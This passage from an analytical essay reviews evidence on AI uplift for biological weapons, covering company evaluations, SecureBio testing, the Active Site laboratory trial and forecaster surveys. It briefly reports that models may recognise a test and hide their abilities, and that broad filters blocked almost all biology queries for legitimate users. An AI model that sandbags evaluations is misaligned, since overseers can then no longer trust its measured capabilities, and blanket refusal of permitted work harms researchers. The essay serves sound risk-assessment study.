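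Peppin and colleagues drew a different conclusion from much the same kind of evidence. They reviewed four early studies of planning with chatbots and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk and that the evidence did not support the popular concern. One study had no internet-only group. RAND's, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without full details. But a small study can easily miss a real effect, and all four used much weaker models than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) therefore presents the company's own trial as an update to the earlier null result.

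In that article, Anthropic called written trials "imperfect proxies", described AI biorisk as a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and acknowledged that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. It argued only that, based on the trial, a model could plausibly help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does.

The precautionary argument has no clear limit, though. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without ASL-3 protections, judging that it did not need them. Sonnet 4 had also beaten the experts on the virology test, and it scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the long virology tasks, above the 0.50 threshold for ruling the ability out. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model remained below the threshold for ruling the ability in. If the tests are too weak to show that Opus 4 is dangerous, it isn't obvious that they are strong enough to show that Sonnet 4 is safe.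 Ho and Berg also considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, so their reasoning seems to call for similar precautions for that model, which OpenAI had not taken.

A false alarm also now restricts legitimate users more than it did when Ho and Berg endorsed the decision. In 2025, Anthropic's filters were meant to block a narrow class of harmful information. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to let biomedical researchers apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards.

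### From novices to experts

After Anthropic stopped trying to rule out help for beginners, it turned to the next safety level, ASL-4, which concerns help for experts and well-resourced groups. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial for ASL-4. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists another trial on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios.

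In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, people working with the model made 4.3 critical errors on average, and none produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2*. With earlier models, the average was 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The newer of the two did worse, so differences of about one error may be noise. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of unofficial notes on the model, gives an internet-only average of 11.6. If that is right, using the model cut errors by well over half, but the resulting plans would still have failed.

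Anthropic has since renamed its thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and that its judgement that the model fell short of CB-2 was "much less clear" than for earlier models. By September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, a more direct claim than its precautionary one about Opus 4. It still placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

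The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports exercises in which experts worked on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The time savings are people's guesses about how they or others would have done unaided, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

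Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not reach CB-2, but asked what number would have triggered the threshold. More than a year earlier, Ho and Berg had wanted to know where Anthropic's thresholds came from. Anthropic had at least published a figure in 2025, although nobody could reach it.

### Outside testers

SecureBio's work for OpenAI partly meets the demand for outside evaluators. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off. Ho and Berg had noticed that readers rarely learn how one lab's model does on another lab's tests. SecureBio helps with this too, because it gives the same tests to models from different companies.

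Refusals make the comparison harder. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer more than 90% of one SecureBio benchmark, and GPT-5.5 refused so many steps of a protein design exercise that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the organisation kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways of getting the best performance. The model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. The report also includes a result that a company might well have preferred not to publicise: with safeguards on, the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

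SecureBio still depends on OpenAI for access and relies partly on benchmarks it wrote. Not every lab has arranged the same scrutiny for every model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had asked no third party to check the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, and that some of Anthropic's own evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts.

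## Laboratory trials with novices

Question tests and written plans don't measure whether someone can do the laboratory work, the subject of OpenAI's claim about o1-preview. In the "gold standard" experiment described in Righetti's August 2024 post, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, some with AI help and some without. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage. They would have to find and adapt a protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the hand skills on their own, and anyone who succeeded would win a lot of money. An expert could supervise, and a trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most dangerous steps.

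If sceptics accepted such a test in advance, a company could use an alarming result to justify a costly response, such as pausing development. Righetti did not say what success rate would be alarming. In a footnote, he wondered whether 5% of people succeeding would be scary enough, or whether it would take 50%.

A commenter asked what it would mean if both groups did well. The reply was that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models probably wouldn't help much, because people could do the work without them. A high success rate with a model therefore means that many people could do the work, but only the difference between the groups indicates how much of the danger comes from AI.

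### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the closest thing to this experiment from June to August 2025. The 153 novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to two groups. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

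The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The success rates below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial.

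| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The difference on the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). The difference in growing cells was closest to significance (P = 0.059), although the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of model users succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the others (P = 0.025). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. This is the trial's best evidence that models helped with hands-on work, but researchers who check several tasks will sometimes find one such result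 by chance.

The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. In a further analysis, the estimated probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

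### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with models and five without, so a little luck could have reversed the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

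Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 17%. A much larger effect, such as a third of the model group finishing, would almost certainly have been statistically significant.

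The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The AI models probably helped a little, but they may have had no effect or slightly hindered the novices.

The 2.62 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's fivefold threshold, so it does not show that the models were about halfway to serious risk. Anthropic's ratio compares average marks for written plans, with credit for partly correct work, while the trial's ratios compare the chances of completing a task in the laboratory. The ratios also have different upper limits, because Anthropic's marks could rise at most fourfold if capped at 100%, whereas a success rate of 6.6% could rise fifteenfold.

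Gains on single tasks can also multiply over a whole project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The estimate for the actual core sequence was lower, with no sign that gains multiplied. But the limit of 2.62 applies to the average novice on a typical task with mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

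### How the trial differed from the proposal

Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, so they did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. They also did the tasks separately, so people who tried to produce a virus received ready-made DNA for it instead of relying on what they had assembled earlier. Hong and colleagues had simplified the DNA task, and Active Site notes that the virus is generally easier to make than influenza. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, whereas Righetti had imagined a large prize for success.

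All of this, apart from the weaker incentive, should make success easier than in Righetti's version. Other rules made it harder, since participants could not ask another person for help, post on a forum or study at home, and had 156 hours in total. A determined attacker would face none of these limits. The 5% to 7% success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many novices could complete a real project.

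The effect on uplift is harder to guess. Models might be particularly useful for planning purchases and setting up equipment, in which case the trial missed some of their value. Or nearly everyone might fail at those stages, with or without a chatbot.

### A small pilot and a study on computers

Los Alamos, which had been developing a laboratory test with OpenAI when o1-preview came out, published a pilot in December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task of getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the o1 group and one in the internet-only group completed the task. After a second attempt, the totals were four and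 three. Chemical analysis confirmed the right protein for three people in the o1 group and two in the internet-only group.

If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching participants than from counting results. In an earlier version of the set-up, ChatGPT could see and talk, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

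The results are very different when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the expert average of about 22%.

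This is strong evidence of uplift on such questions, though it comes from few people. Ten participants without a science background did the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with programming experience did the coding tasks. Some participants already knew how to test and prompt language models. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper.

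### Why did models help less in the laboratory?

The evidence is mixed on whether hand skill explains this result. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which would make sense if beginners learn technique by watching. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience to stop people. One commenter on Righetti's 2024 post, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, also thought inexperience was a weak defence.

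Some failures that looked like poor laboratory skills were the result of bad advice. The DNA task began on a computer, where participants had to choose which pieces to combine. In the original data, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the physical lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many people had requested both right and wrong pieces. In their final attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method.

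That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve (41%) did, about double the 21% from the original count. This may overstate novices' bench skill, because the people who picked the right pieces may have been more able in general. But a model that gives wrong answers to a computer problem can't give its users much of an advantage, however good their bench skills are. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, although better advice won't help a novice who can't carry it out.

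The novices may also have used the models badly. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On questions from LAB-Bench, for instance, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. More use is not enough by itself, because the heaviest users in the laboratory were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The model group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

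Hong and colleagues suggest another reason why high benchmark scores may not carry over to novices. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a bad answer. This may also explain why the computer study found so much uplift. Its participants received well-posed questions, so they did not have to formulate their own, which is the hardest part of asking for help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the two studies and also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

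### What forecasters expected

Most people who predicted the trial's outcome expected models to help more than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

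The virologists' main error was to overestimate how often novices would succeed, and they forecast uplift more accurately. Their median forecasts imply that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' median forecasts imply a doubling.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These changes seem reasonable, because the trial gave evidence against large uplift but did not rule out modest uplift.

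The forecasters were then asked to suppose that a 2026 repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, about twice the earlier figure. So they did not think even a fivefold uplift among novices would make an outbreak five times as likely. They also did not expect the model group to do that well soon, with median forecasts of 7% success in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

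### Two trials a year, and benchmarks in between

Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. In the commentary for METR, Righetti therefore proposed a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are still informative. If a trial's results were worrying, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw it.

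Money is less of an obstacle to such trials than it seems. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Righetti thought people who could run such a study were scarcer than money. The trial had taken a team of four more than a year.

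Righetti also cautioned that trials, like question tests, may underestimate what models can do once people have spent months learning to use them and building tools for them. A trial that finds no effect is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe. Companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to build and refine. Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 was closer to that advice than OpenAI's earlier reliance on its models' limitations.

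SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the quicker tests. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, real-world uplift trials, and actual incidents or near-misses. Tests of the model alone are roughly like test-tube studies in drug development. They provide weaker evidence than a trial with people, but are much cheaper and easier to repeat. A poorly designed trial can also mislead people into concluding that there is no risk when the trial just wasn't able to detect one.

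SecureBio, which wrote some of these benchmarks, acknowledges that developers have an incentive to keep scores on dangerous tasks low, that models may recognise a test and hide what they can do, that answers can leak into training data, and that the relationship between scores and harm is poorly understood. It proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", meaning test results that track how much models help people in a trial. If participants failed because a model gave bad advice on some step, testers could write questions about that step and put them to every later model. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended much the same approach, and the reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts is an early attempt at it.

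This is a sensible use of both kinds of evidence, but it will need more trials. Although one trial with an uncertain effect can identify mistakes worth testing for, establishing how much uplift a given benchmark score corresponds to requires several trials in which uplift differs. Until those trials are done, a company that uses benchmarks to estimate uplift is relying on a relationship that hasn't been tested.

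### Novices or experts?

Some critics think that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a model may become dangerous in expert hands well before it can get a beginner through the work. Trials with novices would then detect the danger late. Past cases lend this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in its weapons programmes, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior American biodefence researcher. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help.

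The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. This calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and doesn't account for how much more likely an expert is to succeed. It also leaves out people with some laboratory experience, whom a model might help most.

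Both groups matter, and a null result for novices is little evidence about the others. This is a weakness of OpenAI's High threshold, which covers only help for novices. Righetti acknowledged in the METR commentary that trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Experts' skills also vary widely. To account for this, researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and compare each person's two results. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind, or a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models.
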